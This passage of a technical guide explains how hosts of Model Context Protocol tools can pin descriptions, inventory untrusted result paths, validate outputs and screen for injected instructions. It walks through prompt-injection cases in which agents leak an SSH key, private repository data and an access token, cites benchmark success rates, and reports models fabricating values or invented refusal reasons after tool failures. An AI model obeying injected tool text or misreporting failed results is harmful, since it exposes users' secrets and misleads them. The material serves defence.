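ETDI can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, which specifies the requests the service behind the tool accepts and what it returns. A change to the contract then forces a new version. But an operator can change the code without changing the contract. In Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them, while still labelled version 1.0. If the operator leaves the definition and contract alone, every signature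 remains valid, and only a separate control that holds the tool to its declared permissions would stop the theft.

Both designs depend on publishers to sign tool definitions and on clients to check the signatures. Bhatt and colleagues expect adoption to be difficult, because publishers would have to manage keys and users would face more approval prompts. Competing proposals, including an Internet-Draft on the IETF's site with its own section on signing tool definitions, make agreement harder. The July 2026 version of MCP has no signature field in its tool definitions. For now, most hosts can pin descriptions but will find few signatures to verify.

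### Comparing again after the first fetch

The July 2026 version requires servers to attach a cache lifetime, `ttlMs`, to every tool list, and the weather server sets it to five minutes. If a client fetches the list at noon and the operator changes a description at 12:02, the client may keep using the noon version until 12:05. But if the client has subscribed to change notices, the server should send one at 12:02, and the client should immediately treat its copy as out of date.

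Neither mechanism guarantees that the client has the current list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the lifetime a hint and lets the server change its tools before the time is up. A client that can't reach the server may also continue with an expired copy. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client has to ask for change notices, the server may not support them, and a broken connection ends the subscription. The July version also dropped the redelivery of missed messages over HTTP. A dishonest operator can also withhold notices.

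These weaknesses matter less for security than they appear to, because a changed description can't reach the model until the client fetches it. A host that compares digests after every fetch will catch the change with or without a notice. With an outdated copy, the model keeps reading the approved text. The usual problem is a failed call, if the tool's parameters have changed. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* gives the Python kit's default cache lifetime as zero, which lets a client fetch and compare the list whenever it needs it.

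The host should hash and compare each tool separately, because a hash of the whole list can change even when every description stays the same. This can happen when a server shows different tools to users with different permissions. It can also happen when a server sends a long list in pages and the tools change between pages, which may cause the client to receive duplicates or miss entries. With separate hashes, the host can treat a tool that has no stored hash as new and ask for approval of that tool alone.

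### Descriptions that don't match the code

Everything so far concerns the description's text. Shi and colleagues tested whether that text is true for their 19,200 tools. Their program, DCIChecker, gathers the code behind a tool and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge it twice, once with a prompt to confirm that the code matches the description and once with a prompt to find a conflict. If the answers differ, DCIChecker uses a further prompt to weigh the reasoning on each side.

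Of the 17,030 tools with descriptions, the program flagged 1,907 (11.2%) as inconsistent with their code. The study's headline figure is 9.93% because its total includes tools without descriptions. The flagged tools were found on 775 servers, 35% of those in the study.

The real figure may be somewhat higher. The researchers checked 400 of the program's verdicts by hand and found that eight of the 200 tools it had flagged were fine, while five of the 200 it had passed were inconsistent. At that error rate, the program would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools among the 15,123 it passed. Correcting for both kinds of error gives roughly 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13%, but this estimate is only approximate because it rests on very few cases.

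Many of these mismatches look like careless documentation. In the largest group, 35.4%, developers had described features that the code didn't have. About a quarter had undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. One tool described as a weather tool looked up exchange rates. A PDF converter described as working locally uploaded the user's file to an outside service.

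The most worrying example was a tool for placing orders on a financial exchange. According to its description, the user had to approve each order, but the code submitted orders immediately. A reviewer who believed the description might well decide that the host didn't need its own approval prompt.

Existing scanners miss most such mismatches. Of 197 that the researchers confirmed by hand, Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 and another scanner, MCP-Shield, flagged 21. DCIChecker found 192, but that comparison favours it heavily because the researchers drew the sample from its verdicts. In a fairer test, they created 280 mismatches by altering sound examples. DCIChecker found 263 of these, Agent Scan 69 and MCP-Shield eight. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield were not designed to compare descriptions with code, so their low scores mainly show that a clean scan is no evidence that a description is accurate.

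Shi and colleagues want registries to make this comparison before publishing a server. This is sensible because a registry can demand the source code, but the user of a remote server usually can't. Even if the code is published, it may differ from what the operator runs.

### Changes behind an unchanged description

A tool's description may match its code at first but stop matching it later. *MCP-38* (2026) describes a server that loads its main code from an outside network each time it runs. Whoever controls that code can change what the tool does without changing the installed package or its description.

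Hashing the code as well as the description narrows this gap. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes that the host record digests of a tool's compiled code, source and dependencies when it registers the tool, then recompute them before every call and stop if any has changed. This works only where the host can read the code. If the tool runs on a remote server, the operator can replace everything behind it, and the host has no code to hash.

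Even knowing exactly which code is running doesn't establish that it is safe. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) makes this point about signed software packages, where the signature also covers any hidden routine or compromised dependency. Someone still has to read the code or limit what it can do.

A weather server that passes all these tests can still return a storm report that a member of the public wrote a minute ago. CTMS covers the output schema, so the host can confirm that the tool still declares a text field for such reports, but the digest doesn't cover the text in that field.

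## Listing what comes back at runtime and who could have written it

The storm report is one field of one result, and a server has many other ways to send text after connection. A developer who wants to check that text needs a list of all these paths, because checking one does not cover the others. The list should also include who could have written the content on each path, since that determines how much scrutiny the content needs.

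### What a result can contain

The Model Context Protocol's tools specification allows a result to contain text, images, audio, links to resources and embedded resources. A resource is a file or other data that a server offers at an address. A result can also contain structured content, which is a JSON value that might hold, for example, a temperature and a humidity reading.

A tool that returns structured content should also send the same JSON as plain text for older clients, but the two versions need not match. In one of the specification's examples, a structured list of two users comes with an English sentence about them. If a host checks the structured version against the output schema but gives the model the text version, the check doesn't cover what the model receives.

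Images and audio arrive as encoded data, so a text scanner finds no words in them, but a model that accepts images can still read a sentence inside one. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* lists text, images and audio among the inputs that can bring in untrusted data.

A resource link contains an address, a name and a description, which the model may read immediately. The document arrives later if the client fetches it, and it needs its own check. Links don't have to appear in the server's list of resources, so someone who reviewed that list may never have seen the document. An embedded resource puts the document directly in the result. The host may also add resources to the context without a tool call, because Model Context Protocol (2026) leaves that choice to the application and gives automatic inclusion as one option.

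Any of these items can carry annotations that state whether the content is for the user or the model, and how important it is. The server writes the annotations too, so a host shouldn't rely on them to decide what to check.

### Error messages

Tool execution errors and protocol errors both contain free text. Clients are advised to pass tool execution errors, which report that a call failed, to the model. They may also pass on protocol errors, which report that the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that doesn't exist.

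Some servers are a front for another company's service and forward its error messages, so the author may be someone the user never approved.

### Requests for more input

Since July 2026, a server has been able to respond to a tool call by requesting more input. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) has the client collect the input and resend the call with the answers attached. The server may then request more input.

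Most such requests are for the user. The server writes a message, and the client displays it with a form to fill in or a web address to open. A hostile message is closer to phishing than to prompt injection, because a person reads it, not the model. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers to ask for passwords, API keys or payment details through a form. A dishonest operator will ignore that rule, so the user's protection comes from the client, which must show which server is asking and let the user decline the request or edit a form before sending it. For a web address, the client must display the domain and get consent before opening the page.

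A server can also send a sampling request, which asks the client to run a language model on a prompt the server supplies. In the specification's example, the server's question is labeled as a user message, and the server also writes the system prompt. Models trained to rank instructions by source would normally give a tool's text the lowest priority, but here the server's text is labeled as system and user text, the two sources they rank highest.

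Model Context Protocol deprecated sampling in July 2026, although it will keep working for at least a year. A host that doesn't need sampling can disable it now by having its client leave it out of the request types it declares support for. Servers may not send undeclared types, and the client can reject any sampling request that arrives anyway.

### Notifications, instructions and delayed results

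Change notices matter mainly because of what the client fetches after them. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a client subscribe to changes in the lists of tools, prompts and resources, and to updates of particular resources. An update to a resource invalidates any earlier check of its content.

Progress reports and log messages, which the server sends back with the reply to the call they concern, belong in the inventory. They normally go to a screen or a log file, but a coding agent that later opens the log file will read them. A server may send log messages only if the client's request asked for them.

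A server can also supply general instructions for the model, which are easy to overlook because they aren't part of any tool definition. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) describes them as optional guidance on how to use the server, delivered with the server's name and version. A hash of each tool definition doesn't cover them, so a host that gives them to the model should pin them separately.

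Under an official extension for long-running tasks, a server can answer a tool call with a handle, and the client requests the result later with a different message, `tasks/get`. A check that runs only on replies to `tools/call` would miss that result.

Interactive panels, another extension, let a server display forms and dashboards inside the host application. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn that an attacker could store hostile web code that a panel later shows to another user. The host must run the panel in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do, but the panel could still display a fake request for a password.

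### The inventory

The server's operator can write anything on every path. For content that other people could write, a developer can use the scale in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which grades content by how exposed it is. The highest grade is for content that anyone who can publish a web page or a software package could write. The next is for content that an attacker would need an account or a role on a platform to write. The lowest is for content that an attacker could change only with local access to the machine.

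The last column below is an example inventory for a weather server that buys its forecasts from another company and accepts storm reports and photographs from the public. Readers can replace it with a column for each server they use.

| Path | Where the content goes | Who could write it, besides the operator | Example: weather server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Model | Upstream services, and anyone whose words the tool fetches | Forecast: upstream service. Storm reports: anyone |
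| Structured content | Model or host software | The same people, field by field | Temperature: upstream service. Report text: anyone |
| Tool execution error | Model | An upstream service whose errors the server forwards | Upstream service |
| Protocol error | Model, if the host allows it | Rarely anyone | Operator only |
| Image or audio | Model or user | Anyone who can upload files to the source | Radar map: upstream service. Storm photographs: anyone |
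| Resource link | Model, then the document if the client fetches it | The document's author | Not used |
| Embedded resource | Model | The document's author | Not used |
| Resource added by the host | Model | The document's author | Not used |
| Request for user input | User | Anyone the message quotes | Operator only |
| Sampling request | A model the client runs | Anyone whose text the server includes | Client declares no support |
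| Progress or log message | Screen or log file | An upstream service whose messages the server repeats | Operator only |
| Change notice | Client, which fetches again | Anyone who can edit the resource concerned | Operator only |
| Server instructions | Model | Rarely anyone | Operator only |
| Delayed task result | Model | The same people as for an immediate result | Not used |
| Interactive panel | User | Anyone whose content the panel displays | Not used |

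Tools meant only to change something can also return text that other people wrote. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found an example in a server for the messaging service Slack, where a tool that renames a user group may include the group's description in its reply. A different person could have written that description earlier. A developer who listed only the tools for reading messages would miss this one.

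### A clean tool that returned a false error

*Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), written for the security firm CyberArk, demonstrates two attacks in which the tool's description is harmless and the hostile text is in its output.

The simpler attack used a calculator tool that added two numbers. Under certain conditions, its code returned a false error message stating that the sum required the user's private SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. The model read the file with another server's tool and called the calculator again with the key in the arguments. The calculator then returned the correct sum, so the user had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

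In the other attack, a weather tool sent a date to an outside weather service and returned whatever came back. The outside service wrote the false error, and the tool's own code contained nothing malicious.

Reading the descriptions would have caught neither attack. A reviewer who also read the calculator's input schema might have asked why addition needed a free-text parameter called `sidenote`. Reading the calculator's source code would have exposed the attack, because the false error was written there. A reviewer reading the weather tool's code could have found only that it forwards an outside company's replies unread. Testing before approval might not have helped, since Kosman points out that the service could behave well until it detects real use.

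At runtime, the host would have had two chances to stop each attack. It could have checked the message, which requested a private key to add two numbers or look up the weather. It could also have checked the second call, where the weather tool needed a five-character date but received a long block of key text.

In both of Kosman's code samples, the tool returns the false error as an ordinary string, so the result wouldn't carry the protocol's error flag. A host that gave extra scrutiny only to flagged errors would have missed both. The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but Kosman gives no success rate.

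### An honest server that relayed a stranger's issue

The GitHub case needed no dishonest company at all. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or request) on most public ones. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through GitHub's official MCP server, staged on demonstration repositories with Claude 4 Opus as the model:

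1. The attacker files an issue on the user's public repository, with instructions for an agent in its text.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The server returns the issue, and the model follows the instructions.
4. The agent reads the user's private repositories, which the same GitHub account can access.
5. The agent publishes what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the project) on the public repository, where anyone can read it.

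The published details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

No review at connection would have caught this, because the operator was reputable, the server worked as intended, and Invariant Labs found no flaw in its code. A user who read the final pull request before approving it would have seen the private details. Claude Desktop asks for such approval by default, but many users choose to allow a tool permanently and stop checking what it does. A rule that kept data from private repositories out of public ones would have prevented the leak even if the user wasn't paying attention.

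The damage also depends on which other tools the agent has. A researcher at GitHub put hostile instructions in GitHub issues and asked Copilot Chat, the assistant in the VS Code editor, about those issues. In one test, the assistant read an access token from a local file and sent it to an outside website without the user's confirmation. In another, it edited a configuration file so that a program of the attacker's choice ran. The VS Code team has since restricted both actions. The hostile text came through the GitHub server, but the tools that did the damage belonged to the editor, so a developer has to read the inventory for the whole host, not one server at a time.

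GitHub later changed its MCP server. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning for exposed credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. That would probably not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, since a salary isn't a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) turned on a filter that removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. The filter helps against instructions a person can't see, but not against instructions written in plain view.

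The third change, an optional Lockdown mode, goes further by withholding content in public repositories written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code. The inventory then lists only the project's own collaborators as possible authors of an issue, instead of anyone with an account. Invariant Labs had argued that GitHub couldn't fix the problem on the server alone. That remains true for projects that need to read strangers' bug reports, but a team that can do without them now has a server-side fix, provided it trusts its collaborators and their accounts are secure.

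### How often attacks in results succeed

Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, established the basic way to measure these attacks, which is to put an instruction in the data a tool returns and count how often the agent follows it. Both predate wide use of MCP and test plain function calling.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran similar tests with real MCP tools. They took 304 working tools from 25 servers and altered copies of them to make 405 attack tools. They then combined 65 ordinary user tasks with six attacker's goals, such as shutting down a program on the user's machine, to produce 2,000 test cases. An attack counted as successful if the machine's state afterwards showed that the attacker had reached the goal. Ten models took part. The benchmark covers twelve kinds of attack, of which these four bear most directly on results and descriptions:

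| Attack | Who wrote the hostile text | Average success | Range across models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pretends to be a message from the user | Server's operator | 45.7% | 0.3% to 91.8% | 0.3% |
| Result is a false error | Server's operator | 39.2% | 1.3% to 85.3% | 1.3% |
| Honest tool returns a poisoned document | Someone else | 20.0% | 0% to 75.0% | 30.0% |
| Tool description contains the instruction | Server's operator | 20.2% | 0% to 66.9% | 48.9% |

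On average, a dishonest server's attacks succeeded about twice as often through its results as through its descriptions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in the tests of descriptions and poisoned documents the agent also had the honest tools, while in the other two tests it had only the altered ones. An agent whose only tool keeps returning an error has more reason to follow the instructions in that error.

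The figure for poisoned documents is also the least certain. Every model's score for this attack is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 tests per model, compared with roughly 300 for each of the other three attacks. Poisoned documents never worked on five of the ten models.

The models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the averages are weak evidence about current ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Their own results for GPT-5 don't fit this conclusion well. It completed 84% of the user's tasks under attack, and attacks on it succeeded less often than average. Shaikh and Montaruli measured very low attack success rates for Anthropic's newest models, which also doesn't fit well.

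GPT-5 almost never obeyed a result disguised as a message from the user, but it followed an instruction in a relayed document in 30% of tests and an instruction in a description in almost half. A supplier's single figure for resistance to injection could hide a gap like this, so anyone choosing a model should ask for a separate figure for each path the deployment uses.

### Predicting which tools relay strangers' text

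Filling in the inventory by hand takes time, and sometimes a tool's description is the only evidence available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers (16%) in the official MCP registry ran remotely and offered neither a package nor a link to source code. They therefore tested whether a language model could use a tool's name, description and input schema to predict whether the tool passes on text that an outsider controls.

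Their program, MCPSEC, first has the model guess where the tool gets its data and how that data reaches the reply. The model then answers four questions about each route:

- Does the outsider's text arrive intact, or does the tool summarise it?
- What access would an attacker need to write it?
- Can the reply hold free text, or only something like a number or an identifier?
- Does the tool filter out instructions?

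The researchers ran MCPSEC, with GPT-5.4 as the model, on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, and it flagged 143. Separately, they confirmed with controlled demonstrations that 95 of the 177 were vulnerable. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of those. A simpler agent, given the same descriptions and a chance to revise its answers, found 81.

A tool is "vulnerable" here if an outsider's instructions can reach the model through it, whether or not any model would obey them. That is the right test for an inventory, which records who could have written the text. Other checks cover how the model reacts.

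The 94 out of 95 is less impressive because MCPSEC flagged 81% of all the tools, and flagging every tool would have found all 95. The researchers couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate because they had no safe or practical way to test some of the other 82 tools, but their review of source code gives a rough idea. Of the 143 attack scenarios MCPSEC proposed, the reviewers judged 35 (24.5%) implausible after reading the code. When they ran the tools, 104 of the 143 returned outside content in a form that could carry instructions.

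Most of the implausible scenarios failed because the tool happened to return only a count, a status code or an identifier, or to rewrite the text on the way. Deliberate defences were rare. Of the 143 flagged tools, 132 had no filter against injected instructions, and only six had an effective one. The researchers advise developers to return an identifier or a status code when the task needs nothing more, so that injected instructions cannot reach the agent.

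Anyone who fills in the table by hand could make the same mistakes as the simpler agent. Twelve of its 14 misses were in tools for collaboration services such as GitHub and Slack. It treated fetching a user's profile or merging a pull request as a routine exchange with a trusted company, and overlooked that other users write the profiles and pull request titles. MCPSEC avoided this by considering each field of the reply separately.

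Such a prediction costs $1.65 per server on average, so a host or registry could run one whenever someone adds a server. It works only for honest servers with accurate descriptions. Shi and colleagues found that many tools' descriptions disagree with their code, and such a tool may still return text its description doesn't cover after MCPSEC clears it.

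## Checking the form of a tool result

A host can reject some bad results without interpreting their text. It can measure a result's length, look for characters that don't belong, and compare the fields with a list of those the tool should return. These checks take little compute and give the same answer every time, so they should run before any check that interprets the text.

### Size, characters and content type

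The size limit comes first because every later check has to process whatever it lets through. The specification's example of a structured weather result is under 100 characters long, so a limit of 1,000 would leave plenty of room. Oversized results are also an ordinary fault. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) records seven issues in which responses were too large or had no limit. A host should reject an oversized structured result, because cutting it short would leave invalid JSON. It can shorten a long document but should add its own note that text is missing.

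Next, the host removes characters that make the text a person sees differ from the text the model receives, such as zero-width characters and characters that change the text's direction. For example, a file named `invoice_fdp.exe`, with a right-to-left override before the `f`, appears on screen as `invoice_exe.pdf`. The host has to decode the JSON before removing these characters, because JSON can represent a zero-width space as the six ordinary characters `\u200b`.

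Some of these characters have legitimate uses. Persian spelling needs one zero-width character, and many emoji need another. A weather tool can do without both, but a mail tool should keep them where the script requires them and flag the rest. Homoglyphs are harder to handle because a Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one is correct in Russian text. The main benefit of cleaning is that the model, the user, the logs and any later scanner all get the same text.

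The host also needs a list of the content types each tool may return. The weather tool may return only text and structured content, so the host can refuse an image, a link or an embedded resource outright. Where a tool may return images, the host should compare the declared type with the data itself, because the server sets the declared type.

This check should run before the agent framework converts the result. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, passed fixed test results through four Python frameworks and recorded the output. Microsoft's Agent Framework kept the text of an embedded resource but dropped its address and type, so a check after conversion could not have distinguished the resource's text from the tool's own text.

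Parsing a result with an official software development kit (SDK) does not replace these checks. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared MCP's message rules with the code of the two most downloaded SDKs and confirmed 13 unenforced rules in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. Most of these rules concern the format of web addresses or encoded data. Both SDKs had passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official test suite. The versions tested follow the November 2025 specification, and later releases may have closed some of the gaps.

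### Validating against an output schema

An output schema lets the host check a structured result field by field. The schema in Model Context Protocol's weather example requires two numbers, temperature and humidity, and a text field called `conditions`.

The official kits do part of the checking that the specification assigns to servers and clients. On the server, the Python kit derives the schema from the return type in the developer's code and checks each result against it before sending. Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output* gives the example of an outside weather service that stops sending humidity. The call then fails with an error, and the model never receives the incomplete report. This catches accidental faults, but a dishonest operator can remove the check.

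The client therefore has to validate results too. According to the developer lorenss-m, the Python kit's client raises an error when a tool doesn't return structured content that matches its schema. lorenss-m proposed adding an optional lenient mode that logs a warning and continues. This would help with badly maintained servers, but a client in lenient mode would effectively have no schema check.

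Error results need their own rule. bokelley reports in *fix(client): skip outputSchema validation when result is an error* that the TypeScript client validates structured content even when the result reports an error, so the application may never see what went wrong. Skipping the schema check for errors would fix this, but would let a dishonest server avoid validation by marking any result as an error. A host that skips the check should apply a separate, stricter form to errors, such as a short list of permitted codes.

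An attacker can also use a schema against the validator, by having it refer to definitions at an outside address or by nesting it so deeply that checking takes a very long time. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, notes that software must not fetch outside definitions automatically and should limit nesting depth and validation time.

### A stricter schema for the weather tool

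The schema is a weak basis for a security check because the server supplies it. A dishonest operator can declare a text field wherever one would be useful. Even the specification's example lets `conditions` hold any text of any length and sets no bounds on the numbers. It also permits extra fields, because JSON Schema allows them unless the schema forbids them.

A host can keep its own schema for each tool it cares about:

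```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "temperature": {"type": "number", "minimum": -90, "maximum": 60},
   "humidity": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 1, "maximum": 100},
   "conditions": {"enum": ["clear", "partly cloudy", "overcast",
                           "rain", "snow", "fog", "thunderstorm"]},
   "observed_at": {"type": "integer"}},
 "required": ["temperature", "humidity", "conditions", "observed_at"],
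 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The temperature bounds are just outside the records for the Earth's surface, about −89°C and 57°C. The lower bound on humidity catches unit errors. The specification's example gives humidity as a percentage, while the Python kit's documentation gives it as a fraction from 0 to 1. If the check allowed any value from 0 to 100, a server could send 0.83 for 83% and pass. Requiring a value above 1 rejects every such fraction, but also rejects an occasional true reading from a very dry desert.

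The fixed list replaces the only free-text field. The host should convert the server's value to lower case before comparing it with the list, or the specification's own "Partly cloudy" would fail. A legitimate value that isn't on the list, such as "Light drizzle", would also fail, so the developer should build the list from real results.

`observed_at` is the time of the reading in seconds since 1970. It is a number because a date written as text would need JSON Schema's date format check, which many validators skip unless the developer turns it on. A schema can't compare a value with the current time, so the host needs a line of ordinary code to reject readings more than, say, two hours old or dated in the future. The specification's example has no `observed_at` field, so this rule works only if the operator supplies one.

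| Result | Specification's example schema | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in place of the temperature | Rejects | Reject: not a number |
| Instruction in `conditions` | Accepts | Reject: not on the list |
| Instruction in an extra field | Accepts | Reject: no extra fields |
| Humidity missing | Rejects | Reject: required field |
| 72, because the server sent Fahrenheit | Accepts | Reject: above 60 |
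| Humidity of 0.83 | Accepts | Reject: too low |
| Yesterday's reading | Accepts | Reject: too old |
| 50, because the server sent Fahrenheit | Accepts | Accept |
| False but plausible temperature | Accepts | Accept |

The last two rows show the limit of range checks. A host that serves only New York could narrow the range to −30 to 45, which would catch the 50 but not a Fahrenheit reading of 40. A dishonest operator can still lie about the weather or the time of the reading, but can no longer write a sentence in any field.

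MCP offers little help with freshness. Its cache lifetimes cover tool lists and resources but not tool results. The roadmap, updated in November, includes plans to add ETags (version labels) for tool results (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host could use an ETag to detect that a result has changed since the last call, but not to find out when the weather station took its reading.

### Tools that declare no schema

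Many popular servers give a client nothing to validate. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey last updated in June 2026, examined the code of 22 open-source servers. Eighteen, including GitHub's, sent only text. Three sent structured content with a text copy. Supabase's server had schemas for its database tools but removed them before clients could see them. The servers were chosen partly to illustrate different designs, so the share that gave clients nothing to validate, 19 out of 22, is not an estimate for all servers.

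A declared schema may not help either. One developer found that Apple's Xcode server declares a schema but returns no structured content (*Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing structredContent*). In the Python kit, a tool whose return type is plain text automatically gets a schema with one text field called `result`, which any text satisfies.

The checks a host can run depend on the format of the text. Eight of the 18 text-only servers sent JSON as text, which a host can parse and check against its own schema. The other ten mostly sent prose, Markdown or similar formats. A host could try to extract the temperature from a sentence, but a small change in the server's wording would break the extraction. For such tools, the size limit and character cleaning may be the only form checks available.

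### When the model reads the other copy

A schema check on the structured copy is wasted if the client then gives the model the text copy, as many clients do. *Structured Content vs Content* examined 19 open-source clients, counting two versions of Microsoft's framework separately. When a result contains both copies, ten clients give the model only the text, five give it both, and four, including VS Code and OpenAI's Codex, give it only the structured copy.

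Cursor appears to have made this mistake. *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped* describes a test in which a user put different random markers in the text and structured copies and asked the model to repeat what it had received. Only the text markers came back, across five test runs and three models. Another user's complaint, *Cursor keeps on validating MCP structuredContent for "isError":true*, describes Cursor checking the structured copy. These are separate reports on the company's forum and may concern different versions.

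Patodiya tested what happens when the copies conflict. In one test result, the structured copy contained the decision "deny" and the text contained "allow". By default, OpenAI's Agents framework and LangChain both put "allow" in the data they prepared for the model. An optional setting in the OpenAI framework switched this to the structured "deny", while LangChain's equivalent setting included both. Patodiya ran no model, so the test doesn't show how a model would have acted on the data.

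The safest remedy is to discard the server's text and write a new version from the validated fields, for example "22.5°C, partly cloudy, humidity 65%", so that the model reads only values that passed validation. This doesn't work for every server. According to the issue *MCP server*, GitLab's command-line tool put page numbers in the structured copy and the output in the text, so discarding the text would have lost the output. The host has to know which copy holds the data for each tool.

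Falling back to the text when the structured copy is missing or faulty would undo the check. FastMCP, a popular Python library for MCP, recommends that fallback in its client documentation. The advice is reasonable for getting an answer from an imperfect server, but it also lets a hostile server escape validation by sending a broken structured copy. Fallbacks cause ordinary errors too. When Patodiya let a program read JSON from the text wherever the structured field was absent, correct readings rose from 49 to 74 out of 96. But the program also returned five wrong values, and it produced a value that wasn't in the original structured result in nine cases, up from two.

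MCP's maintainers acknowledged in August that a server's developer can't know which form of a tool result a client will show the model (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They plan to redesign tool results, and the next specification is due on 30 March 2027.

### Where form checks end

An email tool can't restrict the text of its messages to a fixed list of values. The host can require a valid sender address and a date, and limit the body to 20,000 characters, but an instruction fits in one line. In an issue tracker, even the title is long enough to hold one. A string that satisfies every rule can also contain a false statement, such as a changed bank account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice.

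Form checks can still reduce how much free text the model reads. If a user asks how many issues are open and which is the oldest, the host can pass on issue numbers, dates and status labels and leave out titles and descriptions. But if the user asks what the issues say, the host has to pass on the text and rely on a check of its meaning, such as a classifier.

### What to tell the model when a result fails

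A model that doesn't get a usable value may make one up. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built 1,024 requests for values available only through a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value the result couldn't support, or invented a reason to refuse, such as a company policy. Their main analysis covered the 688 requests within the tool's stated purpose. Under a typical operator's prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly 14.1% of the time.

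The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported the failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Error status, after a server error or timeout | 0% |
| Success status, but the text was cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Success status, but no data | 8.1% |
| Success status, but the needed field was missing | 14.0% |
| Success status, but the data was outdated or unavailable | 18.6% |
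| Success status, but the value was corrupted | 23.3% |
| Success status, but "[REDACTED]" replaced the value | 45.3% |

A host that blanks out one suspicious field and passes on the rest as a success would recreate the worst row in this table. It should replace the whole result with an error. Setting the protocol's error flag may not be enough, because Patodiya found that the flag didn't survive into the final request to the model provider in either OpenAI's or Microsoft's framework. The text itself should state the failure:

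```
{"status": "error",
 "tool": "get_weather",
 "reason": "temperature outside the allowed range",
 "data_available": false,
 "retry_allowed": true}
```

The host should choose the reason for a rejection from a fixed list instead of forwarding the validator's message. Validators often quote the value they rejected, and they may quote the name of an extra field. The server writes both, so an attacker could put an instruction in either and have the host deliver it inside a trusted-looking error. The Python kit's server avoids this by sending the client a generic error and keeping the details in its log.

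A specific reason is still worth giving when the model can act on it. In Caldeira's demonstration with a bank-transfer tool, the agent corrected its request after an error named the missing field, but stopped when the error said only "transfer rejected". Caldeira recommends capping retries and refusing to repeat an identical request. When a result fails the check, the server is usually at fault, so changing the arguments won't help. If the result is an outdated reading, repeating the call once may be worthwhile. If the tool sends money or mail, a malformed reply doesn't mean the action failed, so the host should report the outcome as unknown and prevent an automatic retry.

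Some bad results will pass the host's checks, so the prompt should also tell the model how to report a failure. Sethi and colleagues found no such instruction in the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks. They added one that requires the model to begin its answer with `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The same addition reduced the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'.

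The size of that improvement is less certain for current systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, and another Gemini model judged the answers, but a person checked only 30 of those judgements. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the study can't show how often the added instruction makes a model reject good data. A developer should measure that before adopting the instruction. The model also writes the status line itself, and injected text could influence what it writes, so the host should rely on its own verdict whenever it has one.

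## Screening tool results for hidden instructions

An instruction in the body of an email can pass every check of form. To catch it, the host has to judge what the text means, and it has five main ways to do so. (A token, in the table, is a word or part of a word.)

| Method | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The characters of the result | A match or no match |
| Trained classifier | The result, often in pieces of 512 to 2,048 tokens | A score, which the host compares with a threshold |
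| Second model as judge | The result, sometimes with the user's request | A verdict |
| Extraction | The result and a statement of what the agent needs | Only the needed facts |
| Human review | The result as it appears on the screen | Approval or refusal |

The host then has to decide what to do with a flagged result. If it blocks the result, a false alarm can make the user's whole task fail. If it cuts out the suspicious passage and delivers the rest, the model may invent what is missing, as Sethi and colleagues found with redacted values. If it passes everything on with a warning, the model may follow the instruction anyway.

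### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is high

Suppose an organisation's agents receive 10,000 tool results a day, of which ten are hostile. A detector catches 95% of hostile results and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 9.5 true alerts and 100 false ones, so fewer than one alert in eleven is real. The detector is good by the usual standards, but most of its alerts are false because harmless results outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1. These figures are illustrative, and the real share of hostile results will differ between deployments.

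A user notices the same problem within a single session. If an agent reads 200 harmless results, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1% to raise no more false alarms than true ones.

Whether 1% is tolerable depends on what an alert triggers. If each alert stops the task, most long sessions will fail for no reason. If an alert only sends the result to a slower, more accurate check, that check reads about 110 results a day instead of 10,000.

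### Pattern rules

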